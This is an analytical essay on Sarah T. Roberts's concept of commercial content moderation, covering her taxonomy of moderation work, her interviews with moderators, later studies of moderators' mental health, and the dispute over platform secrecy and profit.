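# Sarah T. Roberts and the Concept of Commercial Content Moderation

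## How Roberts named and defined commercial content moderation

Commercial content moderation (CCM) is the organized, paid screening of what users post to a company's site, platform or brand page. Workers decide which photographs, videos and comments may appear and which must be removed. Sarah T. Roberts, a professor of information studies at UCLA, named the practice, and in her 2014 doctoral dissertation she set out to describe where the work happens, who does it and on what terms.

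People were doing commercial content moderation before it had that name. In July 2010 The New York Times ran a story by Brad Stone headlined "Concern for Those Who Screen the Web for Barbarity". *Policing Web content takes toll on screeners* (2010), The Bend Bulletin's reprint of the story, describes two screening companies. Caleris, an outsourcing firm in West Des Moines, Iowa, reviewed about 4.5 million images a day and offered its workers counseling as a standard benefit. Telecommunications On Demand, near Orlando, Florida, paid $8 to $12 an hour. Its workers went through pages of 300 photographs each and flagged whatever was obviously pornographic or violent, illegal in a certain country, or unacceptable to a particular website. Some 50 workers there reviewed 20 million photographs a week. On a 40-hour week, each worker would have reviewed about 10,000 an hour, or a page of 300 in under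 two minutes.

Roberts, then a doctoral student in library and information science at the University of Illinois, sent the story to friends, colleagues and professors who studied the internet. None of them had heard of the job. Many, when they thought about it, assumed that computers did the screening, Roberts told the journalist Adrian Chen (*The Internet's Invisible Sin-Eaters*). The story became the opening scene of Roberts's dissertation, *Behind the Screen* (2014), which describes workers on $8 an hour whose job sent them to psychologists. That retelling is a little loose, because in the reprinted story the wage belongs to the Florida company and the counseling to the Iowa one.

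### Why "commercial"

Roberts added the word "commercial" to distinguish paid moderation from volunteer moderation, in which members of an online community make and enforce its rules without pay. Volunteers had governed online spaces for years, and Roberts knew this arrangement firsthand from the text-based bulletin boards of the early 1990s, some of which ran on discarded computers in people's closets.

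Companies can also benefit from volunteer moderators. Roberts cited a 2003 study by Hector Postigo of volunteers at America Online (AOL), an internet provider that relied on unpaid moderators, some of whom later sued for payment. "Commercial" in Roberts's phrase refers to the moderator's job rather than the site's owner, so the term covers a contract worker who removes posts for an hourly wage but not an AOL volunteer who removes the same kind of post. Other scholars have since questioned how clearly paid and volunteer moderation can be separated.

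Roberts dates the naming of commercial content moderation (CCM) to the summer of 2010, and UCLA gives the same year. In June 2012, the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Roberts honored with Garfield Dissertation Fellowship* (2012) gave the dissertation's working title as "Behind the Screen: The Hidden Digital Labor of Content Moderators" and did not use the term. The term was in print by July 2013, when the same school's *Roberts, Sweeney travel to Dublin for panel presentation* (2013) included the abstract of Roberts's June 28 talk, "Unseen Agents: Uncovering the Hidden Work of Commercial Content Moderation". An earlier printed use may well exist, perhaps in a conference program or on the blog Roberts kept at the time. In November 2013, the school's *Roberts interviewed by NPR regarding online content moderation* (2013) named CCM as Roberts's research area, but the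 dissertation's working title still used "Online Content Moderation". The full term was on the title page of the finished dissertation, which Roberts signed on April 21, 2014.

This suggests that the term took a few years to settle, though it doesn't contradict the 2010 date, which rests on Roberts's own recollection. In the acknowledgments, Roberts credits Cameron McCarthy's seminar on globalization as the place where she developed a rough concept into a research proposal.

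### What the definition covers

In the dissertation's second chapter, Roberts defines CCM as "the organized practice of screening user-generated content" on internet sites, social media and other online outlets. User-generated content, or UGC, is the text, images and video that users, not the site's owner, make or upload. The definition doesn't mention payment, but the next sentence implies it by assigning the task to "workers". Years later, at the Council on Foreign Relations event *Behind the Screen*, Roberts made payment explicit by describing moderation on behalf of companies "as a for-pay job".

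The dissertation's abstract defines these workers' clients fairly narrowly, as outlets that depend on users' material to attract visits, such as YouTube or Facebook. The dissertation's examples are broader. A British firm called eModeration screened comments and other posts for LEGO, Hyundai and the bank HSBC, none of which depends on customers' uploads for its income. Roberts (2016) adopted the wider scope in *Commercial Content Moderation*, a chapter that introduced the concept to scholars of race, gender and the internet. There, a client may be a company with only a Facebook page or Twitter account to maintain. All these clients have a name to protect. The dissertation gives three purposes for the screening, which are complying with the law, keeping an audience that is willing to visit and upload, and brand protection. Brand protection means keeping the client's name away from material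 that would repel users, customers or advertisers.

Screening can happen before a post goes up or after. Roberts lists several things that can trigger a review:

- a complaint from a site's own moderators or administrators;
- a complaint from an outside party, for instance a company that alleges someone has misused material it owns;
- a report from another user, usually through a "flag" button that sends the post for review.

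The procedure a YouTube spokeswoman described to the Times in 2010 followed the last of these routes. A user flagged a video, software scanned it for signs of a violation, and then a moderator YouTube employed on a one-year contract looked at it.

Moderation decisions require more knowledge than the wage would suggest. Roberts argues that a moderator has to know the tastes of the site's presumed audience and the culture of the places where the platform and that audience are, which may be far from where the moderator works. The moderator also needs to know the language of the post (possibly a second language), the relevant law, and the site's own rules. Chen describes a moderator in the Philippines who had to rule on a user's post about wanting a gay experience. The service allowed the post if it was a confession of hidden desire but not if it was a request for a hookup, and the same words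 could mean either. Software of the time could help with simpler cases by searching for banned words, measuring how much of an image was bare skin, or matching copyrighted material, but Roberts judged that most uploads under review still needed a person.

Roberts has been less consistent about whether CCM is an industry. The dissertation calls it "a nascent industry" in one passage and a "nascent and dispersed practice" in another. *Professor uncovers the Internet's hidden labour force*, a March 2014 article in FIMS News, also uses both descriptions. In the 2016 chapter, Roberts settles on the second, writing that CCM is "not an industry unto itself, per se", but a series of practices with shared characteristics found in many kinds of workplace. The later wording fits the evidence better. Roberts had found no trade association, and executives in the business said that even they could not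 estimate its size. A social media company, a call center and an online marketplace for odd jobs can all supply moderation without belonging to the same industry.

### Four ways to organize the work

That variety is why Roberts drew up a taxonomy, which sorts the work by where it takes place and on what terms.

| Arrangement | Location | Employer | Status | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | On the premises of the company that needs the screening | That company, or a contracting firm that supplies it with staff | Anything from full-time employee to part-time or limited-term worker | Salaried or hourly; typically the best of the four |
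| Boutique | At a specialist firm, or dispersed around the world | A firm that specializes in moderation or in managing brands online | From permanent employee to contractor for a single job | No typical level given |
| Call center | Large centers, many of them open around the clock | A third-party outsourcing company with many clients | Usually an employee of the call center | Varies by country; in the United States, hourly and relatively low |
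| Microlabor site | Anywhere with an internet connection | No lasting employer; a client pays through the site | No official status with any company | Per task, often a matter of pennies |

"In-house" is the category most likely to mislead, because it means little more than that the moderator works in the company's building. The moderator may be employed by a staffing firm and have to leave when the contract ends, while the person at the next desk is a full employee with benefits.

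A single company can also use several arrangements at once. In Roberts's example, a platform has a team of contract workers at its headquarters, paid by an outsourcing firm, who share cases with call centers in Manila or in Gurgaon, India. Another company might hire a boutique firm to manage its whole online image, or send large numbers of uploads to a microlabor site piece by piece. A user who flags a photograph cannot know which of these workers will look at it.

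#### Caleris and the meaning of outsourcing

Caleris is one of the call centers. From 2011 to 2013, its homepage showed cornfields and a red barn beside the slogan "Outsource to Iowa, not India". A co-founder, Sheldon Ohringer, told prospective clients that Iowans' values tended to match America's view of what is appropriate in users' posts. Roberts read the slogan as xenophobic, and also as a sign that the meaning of outsourcing had changed. Caleris served American companies from within the United States, yet it called its service outsourcing and named India as the competition, not neighboring Illinois or Wisconsin. Roberts concluded that "outsourcing" had come to mean a type of contract and a level of wage, wherever the worker lived.

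The slogan also made the workers' culture a selling point. MicroSourcing, a firm in the Philippines, made a similar pitch, promising clients staff with excellent English and a grasp of Western slang. Roberts closely read such companies' websites as evidence of how they sold moderation. But the dissertation relies solely on press reports for conditions inside Caleris, since no one who worked there volunteered for an interview.

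#### Pennies per image

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a microlabor site, where clients post small tasks that workers anywhere can take on. In October 2011, Roberts found a task there that paid one cent to view a possibly offensive image and make a decision about it. To earn $8 an hour at that rate, a worker would have to judge 800 images an hour, or one every four and a half seconds.

One cent per image is not low compared with the Florida company's figures, though. Its workers, who scanned 10,000 photographs an hour for $8 to $12, earned about a tenth of a cent for each. The comparison is rough, because scanning a page of 300 pictures is a different task from judging a single one. Still, like Roberts's taxonomy, it draws attention to the terms of the work more than the price per image. An hourly worker gets paid when the queue is slow and, as one of the Florida screeners told the Times, can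 turn to the next cubicle for support after a bad picture. A pieceworker on Mechanical Turk has no guaranteed hours, no benefits and no colleagues nearby.

#### The oDesk documents

Facebook's use of such a site became public in 2012. In 2010 a company spokesman had told the Times that Facebook employees in Palo Alto and Dublin reviewed what users reported, and that the company had tried outsourcing photo review but had not done so widely. Several people who had screened Facebook material through oDesk, a freelance marketplace, later contacted Chen, then a staff writer at the website Gawker. Most had left the job, and many lived outside the United States. They gave Chen internal training and quality-control documents, which Gawker reported on that February.

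The documents included an operations manual for moderators, with specialized protocols for images of animal abuse, child abuse, gore and racism. Companies normally treat such detailed rules as trade secrets. Roberts inferred from these protocols that such images arrived often, which is a fair inference, although the protocols don't show how many arrived. A few months later, Facebook published a diagram of how a user's report moves through the company to "staffers" in several offices around the world. Roberts objected that Facebook had left out how much material was reported and the terms on which the staffers worked.

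After a reporting trip to the Philippines in 2014, Chen told Roberts that surprisingly little moderation went through crowdsourcing sites like oDesk, and that one crowdsourcing company, CrowdFlower, had closed its photo moderation tool because it did not work well enough. The job seemed to need training and steady staff. Chen also found that the big Philippine outsourcing firms employed moderators full time, with benefits, whereas Roberts had described contract and temporary work as the usual pattern at every level of the taxonomy. The four categories still hold, but the microlabor site seems to be a smaller part of the whole than its place in the dissertation implies.

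### Knowledge labor without the rewards

Roberts classed moderation as "knowledge labor", work that produces or handles information instead of physical goods. She chose the label to challenge the hopeful forecast that the sociologist Daniel Bell made in *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973). Bell predicted that Western economies would shift from making goods to providing services, that technical and scientific workers would grow in number and importance, and that new knowledge would become the chief product. In Roberts's summary, workers would leave the factory for the office and have better jobs and more leisure.

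Moderators are knowledge workers who sit at screens in offices, depend on global networks and spend the day making judgments about language, culture and law, but their working conditions look more like those of the factory hands whom Bell expected to see less of. Roberts drew on Ursula Huws, a scholar of work who had studied call centers, for the point that a job can be white-collar and require considerable knowledge while machines set its pace and managers control it as they would an assembly line. Microlabor sites go further by splitting the judgment itself into tasks that pay one cent each. Roberts cited research on Mechanical Turk which found that many people used the site as a part-time or full-time job for $2 an hour or less, and she called the global search for such workers a possible "race to the bottom".

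Roberts suggested that moderators might straddle two categories of knowledge worker described by the media theorist Christian Fuchs. Direct knowledge workers make information goods for sale, such as software or films, while indirect ones sustain the social conditions that paid work depends on, for example through education or care. Moderators need the specialized judgment of direct workers, but they create nothing new. They only pass along or hold back what other people have made, which Roberts called "an act of processing".

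The case of the moderators undercuts Bell's assumption that skills like theirs bring good pay and standing. A moderator may need two languages and a working knowledge of another country's taboos, yet an employer can hire someone with those skills by the hour at call-center rates. This does not refute Bell's whole forecast. Roberts grants that many of his predictions had come true by the late 1980s, and one badly paid occupation cannot show that knowledge work in general failed to improve people's lives.

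### From the dissertation to the book

Roberts published the idea in several places over the next five years, beginning with the 2014 dissertation, *Behind the Screen: The Hidden Digital Labor of Commercial Content Moderation*. *Digital Refuse*, a January 2016 article in *Wi: Journal of Mobile Media*, discussed CCM alongside the international trade in Canadian garbage. That year Roberts also published a short piece, *In/visibility*, in the collection *Surplus3: Labour and the Digital*, and the chapter "Commercial Content Moderation: Digital Laborers' Dirty Work" in *The Intersectional Internet*, edited by Safiya Noble and Brendesha Tynes.

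The book *Behind the Screen: Content Moderation in the Shadows of Social Media* (Roberts, 2019) kept the dissertation's main title with a new subtitle and extended the interviews from Silicon Valley to the Philippines. Its abstract again calls CCM an industry. It puts the number of commercial moderators on mainstream platforms at more than 100,000 and lists training artificial intelligence systems among their tasks, which the 2014 definition did not.

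## What seven interviews showed about the work

Most of Roberts's firsthand information about the job came from interviews she conducted with seven people between June 2012 and January 2013. Three worked or had recently worked at MegaTech, her pseudonym for a large social media company in Silicon Valley. Two came from a Canadian boutique firm she called OnlineExperts, and two from a digital news company she called YouNews.

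### Finding people who would talk

Roberts tried to recruit workers from Caleris in Iowa through flyers and conversations with local public librarians, but no one volunteered. She suspected that the press coverage had led employers to warn their staff against talking. She found the two people from YouNews through personal contacts, and an acquaintance of one of the MegaTech workers put her in touch with that team. She also emailed firms cold, and OnlineExperts replied. Its chief operations officer gave her an interview and picked moderators for her to approach. She interviewed one of them, who lived in Scotland.

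Several of the moderators broke non-disclosure agreements by speaking to Roberts, so she changed every name and removed identifying details. The interviews were semi-structured. She had a list of 13 questions, ranging from how people found the job to how it made them feel, but let the conversation wander. Roberts chose not to ask about the worst thing anyone had seen, because journalists were already covering that angle and the question risked upsetting people again. All three MegaTech workers raised the subject anyway.

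Roberts analyzed the transcripts using grounded theory, a method in which the researcher builds categories from the data instead of testing a hypothesis. She labeled passages by theme, compared them across interviews and revised the labels as she went. After each interview, she also wrote memos about the person's manner and her own reactions, and she analyzed these the same way. Her impressions of the workers therefore became part of the data, which matters for her later conclusions about harm.

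### A flagged video at MegaTech

The MegaTech interviews give the clearest picture of the work itself. Max Breen, 24, had left about a year earlier. Josh Santos, also 24, was in his last week, and Caitlyn Brooks, 23, had been there for three months. Between them, they described how a video moved through the system:

1. A user pressed the flag button under the video.
2. Software checked for problems such as copyright violations and pornography. If it neither cleared nor removed the video, a person had to look.
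3. A moderator chose a queue and received a batch of ten videos.
4. Each video appeared as a page of still images, about 30 in Max's time and 40 in Josh's, so the moderator rarely had to play it.
5. The moderator pressed a hot key that corresponded to one of the company's rules, or left the video up, and went on to the next. After the tenth, the system supplied another batch.

Max estimated that he got through 1,500 to 2,000 videos a day. Over an eight-hour day, that averages 14 to 19 seconds per video, and less after breaks and meetings. By the end of his contract, Max needed only one to three seconds for a typical video, which left time for those he had to watch. Caitlyn said the team tried to review every video within an hour of it being flagged.

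Moderators could send a doubtful video to a second tier for discussion, or one in Hungarian to a Hungarian queue. For child sexual abuse, they used a hot key to forward the video and its data to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse for such reports. Suicide threats went to the Security and Policy group, or SecPol, the full-time employees who wrote the rules and dealt with the police.

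Josh was proud of having simplified the procedure for suicide threats. Colleagues had found the old one so cumbersome that many didn't use it. By his count, the authorities credited the team with preventing nine suicides, out of about 800 videos. The team heard back only when things had gone well, so these figures don't give a success rate, and Josh wondered what had happened to everyone else. He also suspected that bullying on MegaTech had driven some of these users to despair, which he felt his colleagues preferred not to discuss.

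About four months into Josh's contract, MegaTech moved spam and pornography to a team in India. Josh estimated that these made up 60–70% of the volume. They were also the quickest to judge, so the move disrupted the productivity figures managers used to rate the California team. A 15-minute speech to a webcam might be hate speech or merely a conspiracy theory, and someone had to watch it to find out. Although the team now handled fewer videos, a larger share of them were violent, hateful or hard to classify.

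Max and Josh both doubted that Indian workers could apply American rules well. Max had heard that an earlier attempt failed because the moderators removed family beach photographs that showed bikinis. But Josh said that MegaTech had trained the new team less thoroughly than his own, which could account for some of the mistakes he blamed on culture.

### One year at a time

None of the three worked for MegaTech directly. Max worked for one of three staffing companies that supplied the team, and it recruited humanities graduates from well-known universities. The contract lasted a year. After a compulsory three-month break, a moderator could return for a second and final year.

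The moderators were paid hourly, and the pay was good by the standards of recent graduates in a weak economy. Josh earned about three times what he had made as a restaurant server. But the job came without health insurance, and the moderators couldn't use the climbing wall in the lobby because the company's policy didn't cover them. Caitlyn mentioned a medical plan that included one session with a psychiatrist, so workers may have been able to buy some coverage. Many hoped for a permanent job. Max knew of two people who got one, and he understood that the company had promised one of them, an Arabic speaker, a permanent job from the start. Josh thought that competition for these jobs had spoiled the friendships that made the work bearable in Max's time.

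MegaTech was a rich company, but it used temporary staff for work it couldn't do without. Josh had heard that a longer stint would be psychologically harmful. He added that moderators slowed down after their first few months because unusual cases made them more cautious. Max thought that people who stayed longer would strike or quit. Roberts argued that the arrangement was deliberate. Constant turnover made it hard for workers to organize, and the company could deny responsibility for harm that appeared after workers had left. Both effects benefit an employer, but Roberts didn't interview any MegaTech managers or cite any internal documents about the decision, so the motive remains an inference.

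### What the workers said about harm

Max told Roberts that he handled stress well, but also that he had gained weight and drunk more. He said that after months of gory footage from the Arab Spring uprisings, he tried to break up with his girlfriend. She refused to accept the breakup without a reason, and as they talked he realized that he was redirecting his work problems toward her. He had told her little about the videos because he didn't want to burden her.

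Josh called his year at MegaTech "one of the least stressful years of my life". He said violence and pornography didn't bother him, but hate speech and the sound of someone screaming or crying did. Caitlyn described herself as "pretty fine", though after a disturbing video she sometimes had to stop and talk to a colleague.

A counselor began visiting the team in Max's last month, but few people used the service. Max thought the sessions should be compulsory, since moderators would hesitate to burden even a professional. Caitlyn went to a group session in a good mood and came out more stressed.

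All three moderators, Roberts wrote, assured her that the job had not particularly affected them and then described ways in which it had. She called this a "lack of self-awareness" and plausibly attributed it to the job's main qualification, which was being able to cope with the material. Moderators who admitted to struggling would therefore be admitting that they were bad at the job.

The denial reading fits Max best, but he said he had handled the job less well than he expected and called its effects "permanently damaging", which sounds more like hindsight than denial. The case is weaker for Josh, who did not contradict himself by saying that some material bothered him and some didn't. Caitlyn's need for a break shows that a video upset her at the time, but not that it did lasting damage. If workers who report harm count as evidence of harm, and workers who report none count as being in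 denial, no answer could have counted against the conclusion. Roberts also had no measure of how the three were before they took the job, and she acknowledged that the long-term effects were unknown.

### Moderating from home

OnlineExperts had no offices. Its 260 staff worked from home in various countries, moderating in about 20 languages for roughly $10 an hour. Rick Roth, the chief operations officer, had joined in 2008 as its seventh employee and moderated comments himself before moving into management. He spoke to Roberts from his home in Mexico. Thirteen managers each ran a chat room where a team could exchange warnings and vent frustration.

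Moderators there might cover several clients in one shift, each with different rules, and had to put those rules above their own beliefs. The firm first hired students to moderate news sites but found that they knew too little history. It replaced them with people over 40, then went back to younger staff when clients wanted help with Facebook. The job also included writing posts, sometimes in the brand's name and sometimes posing as an ordinary customer.

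Roth worried that home workers could not switch off. Some stayed in the chat rooms for hours after their shifts, and some told the firm that hateful comments kept them awake. Roth himself used to jump in the pool and forget about it. Roberts treated his account as a manager's view of other people's distress. She was less careful about the workers' employment status, writing that everyone at the firm counted as a contractor. Roth had said that they were all employees, some of whom, including those abroad, were long-term contractors.

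Melinda Green's account of YouNews is the bleakest that Roberts quotes, although Green moderated mainly written comments. She worked from Los Angeles in 2007 and 2008, on a contract she got through her partner, a company executive who was in the room during the interview. Software blocked common slurs, but users got around it with asterisks or insults that she had to look up. Green, who is queer, spent her days reading homophobic abuse, rape jokes and threats of damnation. "I used to call myself a sin eater," she told Roberts. She cried often, felt dirty and slipped out of class to check the comments.

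Green blamed much of this on how little she could do. She also volunteered as a moderator on a site called DearDiary, where she helped run a discussion group about racism. The moderators there could amend the rules, issue warnings and suggest reading to offenders, and members helped to keep order. At YouNews she could delete or report a comment, but the same abuse would turn up elsewhere. Green's openness about the harm complicates Roberts's account of denial. Her experience also suggests that a moderator can suffer badly without seeing graphic video, and that a lack of control may be part of the reason.

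### How far seven interviews can go

Seven people is a very small sample, and two of them were executives. Roberts quotes only five at any length in the chapters on her findings. The three MegaTech workers came from one small team, and Max had recommended Josh for the job. All seven were Western and spoke English. The sample included no one from call centers or microlabor sites, two of the four work arrangements in Roberts's taxonomy.

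Roberts answered the objection in advance, drawing on Irving Seidman's handbook on qualitative interviewing. Seidman argued that a random sample is impossible because people have to agree to an interview, so the researcher should aim for depth. If people with quite different lives describe similar pressures, that can reveal a common structure. This is a reasonable defense of Roberts's claims about how the work was organized, since three colleagues can describe a queue or a contract reliably, particularly when their accounts agree. But in-depth interviews with seven people cannot establish how many moderators suffer harm or whether Green's distress was typical. Roberts acknowledged this limit in her conclusion, where she described her participants as seven among a number she could not count, and named the Philippines as the next place to go.

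Roberts's 2019 book includes interviews with five moderators in Eastwood City, an outsourcing district of Metro Manila. Jacobin's review of the book, *The Internet’s Invisible Cleanup Crew*, places the meeting in a coffee shop near a monument to the outsourcing industry's workers. According to the same review, Filipino workers tended to take moderation jobs when they couldn't get more competitive call-center jobs. Akgul, who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics, reports that the five handled profiles for a dating app. Their quota had risen from 100 items an hour to 150, or from 36 seconds each to 24, while their team had shrunk from 105 people to 24. The workers attributed the higher quota partly to cheaper competition from India, where MegaTech had sent its simplest work. These five interviews don't make the sample representative, but they fill the dissertation's largest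 gap by adding call-center workers from outside the West.

### What larger studies have found

Psychologists have since studied harm in larger groups of moderators. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at one international company, about 80% of its moderation staff. The high response rate matters because earlier surveys had recruited anonymously online, where the people most affected may be the most likely to reply. Of the moderators surveyed, 24.4% had moderate-to-severe psychological distress, compared with 34.6% in one of those earlier surveys. Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored worse than those who saw it less often. But half of those who had moved into moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved, which makes Josh's claim about a low-stress year easier to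 believe.

Estimates of mental illness among moderators depend heavily on how it is measured. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports questionnaire results from 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26% scored above the threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 48.5% above the one for depression. The researchers also studied 19 moderators in the Seattle area and a comparison group of 26 people in technical support or data labeling. Five of the 19 moderators passed the PTSD threshold on the questionnaire, but when trained clinicians interviewed them, only one met the criteria for a diagnosis. Survey percentages are therefore better read as signs of distress than as counts of illness. Even so, the clinicians rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as clearly more severe than those of the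 comparison group.

Some of these results relate to what the MegaTech workers told Roberts. In the international sample, moderators who had told fewer people about their job tended to have worse symptoms. That fits Max's regret about keeping quiet, though people who feel worse may also choose to say less. *Content moderator coping strategies*, based on an anonymous survey, links support from colleagues with lower distress, and heavier drinking and smoking with more symptoms. Max said that a friendly team got him through the day and that he drank more at home.

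The most reassuring figures come from TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employs moderators and offered them resilience training. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 of them for up to 18 months and found no significant rise in secondary traumatic stress, the strain of repeated contact with other people's suffering. But the researchers worked for TaskUs, the company screened applicants for psychological risk, and there was no comparison group without the training. Only 131 of the 311 had data at the last stage, and if the people who were struggling had already left, the average would look healthier than it should.

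Roberts most wanted to follow former workers, and Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) included 83 of them among the 134 African moderators they surveyed for *Beyond Content Exposure*. Over half of the moderators surveyed (55%) scored in the two highest bands for distress, and former moderators scored significantly worse than current ones. In 15 follow-up interviews, workers blamed low pay, expired work permits and poor counseling as well as the content. The researchers recruited through moderators' online groups, which may have drawn in people with grievances. They also left out Meta's current moderators, who might have faced scrutiny from their employers for taking part. As a result, all 49 Meta moderators in the survey were former ones. Because Meta moderators reported more distress than TikTok's, some of the gap between former and current workers may reflect where they worked rather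 than what happened after they left.

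## The 2016 chapter and the dispute over secrecy and profit

The MegaTech moderators also described the rules they worked under, and Roberts used their accounts in her 2016 chapter, "Digital Laborers' Dirty Work". The chapter focuses more on how moderation shapes everyone else's view of the internet than on how the job affects moderators. Roberts argues that companies choose how much racist, sexist and violent material to host, that money influences the choice, and that secrecy keeps users from noticing it.

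### The argument in steps

1. Platforms need uploads. Roberts calls them "essentially empty vessels", with nothing to attract visitors until users fill them.
2. Shocking, prurient or racist posts can draw large audiences, which makes them valuable to a company that sells advertising.
3. The same posts can drive users away and damage the brand. Moderators have to weigh a post's appeal against the offense it may cause, under rules the company has written.
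4. Users never see this weighing. They see what stayed up and take it for a natural reflection of the culture.

This is why, on Roberts's account, a good moderator leaves no trace. A deleted post disappears, and an approved post looks the same as one that nobody has checked. Someone who comes across a racist video cannot tell whether an employee watched it and allowed it under a rule. Roberts worries that viewers will conclude that such videos are just what people make and like.

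Platforms need users to upload content, but Roberts has much better evidence that companies knowingly keep offensive material than that they do so for money.

### MegaTech's rules

SecPol, MegaTech's policy group, had only four or five members. Its rules ran to dozens of pages, which users never saw. Moderators could send SecPol a video if they thought the rules led to the wrong decision, and the two teams met every week to discuss such cases.

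Some meetings dealt with a single policy, such as the one on blackface (the use of makeup to caricature Black people). Max Breen told Roberts that MegaTech did not treat blackface as hate speech "by default". He objected strongly and said he had "probably ten meltdowns" over it. He said SecPol always let him speak but never changed the rule.

This is the chapter's best evidence that racist material can stay online because a company has decided to allow it. SecPol knew the objection and rejected it, but its reasons are less clear. Roberts argues that MegaTech preferred to allow too much because a reputation for strictness would lose it users, and with them the audience it offers advertisers. But she quotes nobody from SecPol. The words "by default" also suggest that MegaTech could still remove a blackface video if something else about it was hateful. A policy team might write such a rule to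 protect documentaries about minstrel shows, or to keep the definition of hate speech narrow.

Roberts's dissertation gives another example of a contested rule. During the Arab Spring, MegaTech kept gory footage up behind an age warning because, Max said, activists in those countries had nowhere else to upload it. The company later did the same for Syria. Josh Santos recalled that the team left up a video of a school bombing that had killed some 20 children. But MegaTech removed equally violent footage from Mexico's drug war. When Josh and a colleague complained, SecPol replied that the drug war wasn't newsworthy enough, and it said the same about fighting in a remote part of Russia. Caitlyn Brooks also said the company treated footage from Syria and Mexico differently, but she didn't know why.

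Roberts saw a danger that such choices would end up supporting American foreign policy. Josh thought they simply reflected one SecPol member's passionate interest in the Middle East. If he was right, a single employee's interests could influence which wars millions of people saw, but that has little to do with profit.

Josh also claimed that MegaTech changed its policies only when it faced a legal or publicity problem. He said the company allowed Al-Qaeda's videos until a newspaper, he thought The New York Times, reported on them, and that SecPol then wrote a policy on foreign terrorist organizations. Other accounts of the industry describe similar pressures. When Facebook's internal rules leaked in 2017, The Media Online (2017) wrote that they showed the "scars" of past legal and public relations battles. According to Clio and the Contemporary's *From Counterterrorism to Content Moderation*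 (2026), government pressure led Facebook and others to build tools against Al-Qaeda and ISIS.

Still, "only" is too strong. Josh told Roberts that the rules followed what society found acceptable, and he mentioned no scandal behind the decision to remove the Mexican footage.

### "Bed Intruder" and the Adams video

Roberts used the song "Bed Intruder" to show that racist humor sells. A local news program in Huntsville, Alabama, had interviewed Antoine Dodson, a young Black man, after an intruder tried to rape his sister in her bedroom. In 2010 the Gregory Brothers, a group of young White musicians, set the interview to music. The song drew millions of views and led to ringtones, iTunes sales and Halloween costumes, which some people wore with blackface.

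Roberts places the video in the tradition of American minstrelsy. She argues that the joke depended on Dodson's race, poverty and effeminate manner, and that it obscured the attack on his sister. Against this reading, she reports that Dodson had a deal with the producers that paid him for the use of his likeness. She also cites the media scholar Amber Johnson, who argued that his business sense and care for his family challenged stereotypes about poor, uneducated people. Roberts answered that the blackface costumes suggested many viewers had missed the point. Remixers later made a cruder imitation by adding pictures of dancing gorillas to an interview with a Black woman who had escaped an apartment fire.

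"Bed Intruder" supports the claim that such material can make money, but it doesn't support any claim about moderators, because Roberts has no evidence that anyone at YouTube reviewed the video or that it broke a rule.

The other main case does involve an apparent violation of YouTube's guidelines, which prohibited shocking content and violence against children. In 2004 Hillary Adams, a teenager in Texas, secretly filmed her father, a family court judge, beating her with a belt after he caught her getting material online without paying for it. Several years later she posted the video on YouTube, where it got over two million views in two days. Roberts wrote that for the video to stay up, Adams "must have had someone in YouTube's CCM group on her side".

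Roberts also discusses other violent videos that served a cause. The musician Yasiin Bey underwent force-feeding on camera to protest the treatment of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, and bystanders and surveillance cameras recorded police killings of Black people, including Eric Garner and 12-year-old Tamir Rice. Such recordings often contradicted the official account. A platform that removed all violence would have removed them too. But when Roberts rewatched some of the videos she discussed, she noticed advertisements before several. She concluded that the choice of what stays up "must, at some level, be a monetary one".

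### The companies' case

In "Digital Refuse", Roberts reports that companies kept their rules private partly because users could game published rules and competitors could learn from them. Even Max, who had fought SecPol over blackface, shared the worry about gaming and said that public rules would be easy to skirt. He also described adults who asked bored teenagers on MegaTech to perform dares that the teenagers didn't realize were sexual. Those adults could have used an exact public list of forbidden dares to work out what to ask for instead.

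The concern about competitors is also understandable, because MegaTech had worked out its rules case by case in weekly meetings, and a rival could have copied them without doing the same work.

Roberts suspected that secrecy had other advantages. Publishing detailed rules would have revealed how much ugly material reached a site that presented itself as fun, and drawn attention to the people who removed it. Vague public guidelines also gave the company what Max called "wiggle room". The secrecy could have served both these purposes and the ones the companies stated.

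In May 2017, Facebook's head of global policy management, Monika Bickert (2017), made the company's case in *Facebook's Community Standards*. She wrote that Facebook withheld some details to avoid encouraging "workarounds". She also defended leaving up, behind a warning screen, videos of Syrian children dying after a chemical attack. The videos had caused international outrage and drawn new attention to the war. Bickert wrote that no universal legal standard could resolve the tension between bearing witness to violence and gawking at it. Her example is the strongest argument for permissive rules, because a moderator who deletes such a video protects some viewers from distress but may also destroy the public's best evidence of a crime.

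YouTube (2019) denied the charge about profit in a letter to creators from its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki. She wrote that problematic content made up a fraction of 1% of what was on the site, and that it was "simply not true" that YouTube hesitated to act because such content helped its business. She argued, as Spary reported in the trade magazine Campaign Asia, that YouTube would eventually lose the trust of its users, advertisers and creators if it did too little. In a later opinion piece, *Free Speech and Corporate Responsibility Can Coexist Online*, the company added that advertisers had pulled their spending when their ads ran beside problematic content.

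This is a good answer to the claim that shocking videos are pure profit. But it is also a commercial argument, and Roberts had already included brand damage in her account. She and YouTube agree that money matters but disagree about whether it is usually a reason to keep such videos or to remove them.

#### What Facebook later published

In April 2018, less than a year after defending some secrecy, Facebook released the guidelines its moderators used. Bickert (2018), in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*, said the public standards now closely mirrored the internal ones. Facebook made the change, she wrote, so that people would understand where it drew the line and experts could suggest improvements. She didn't return to the problem of workarounds. Facebook had evidently decided it could accept the risk, at least for most of its rules.

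Facebook put its defense of expression in writing when it published its rules. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Facebook would allow posts that some people found objectionable unless removing them could prevent a specific harm. It would also often allow posts that broke its rules if they were newsworthy or important to the public interest. This resembles MegaTech's treatment of Syria, except that users could now read the principle and dispute it.

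Facebook also began to let users appeal when it removed a post for nudity or sexual activity, hate speech or graphic violence. A person would review the case, typically within 24 hours. At first, nobody could appeal a decision to leave a reported post up, so a user in Max's position, who objected to something Facebook allowed, gained only an explanation. Bickert said Facebook was working on allowing such appeals.

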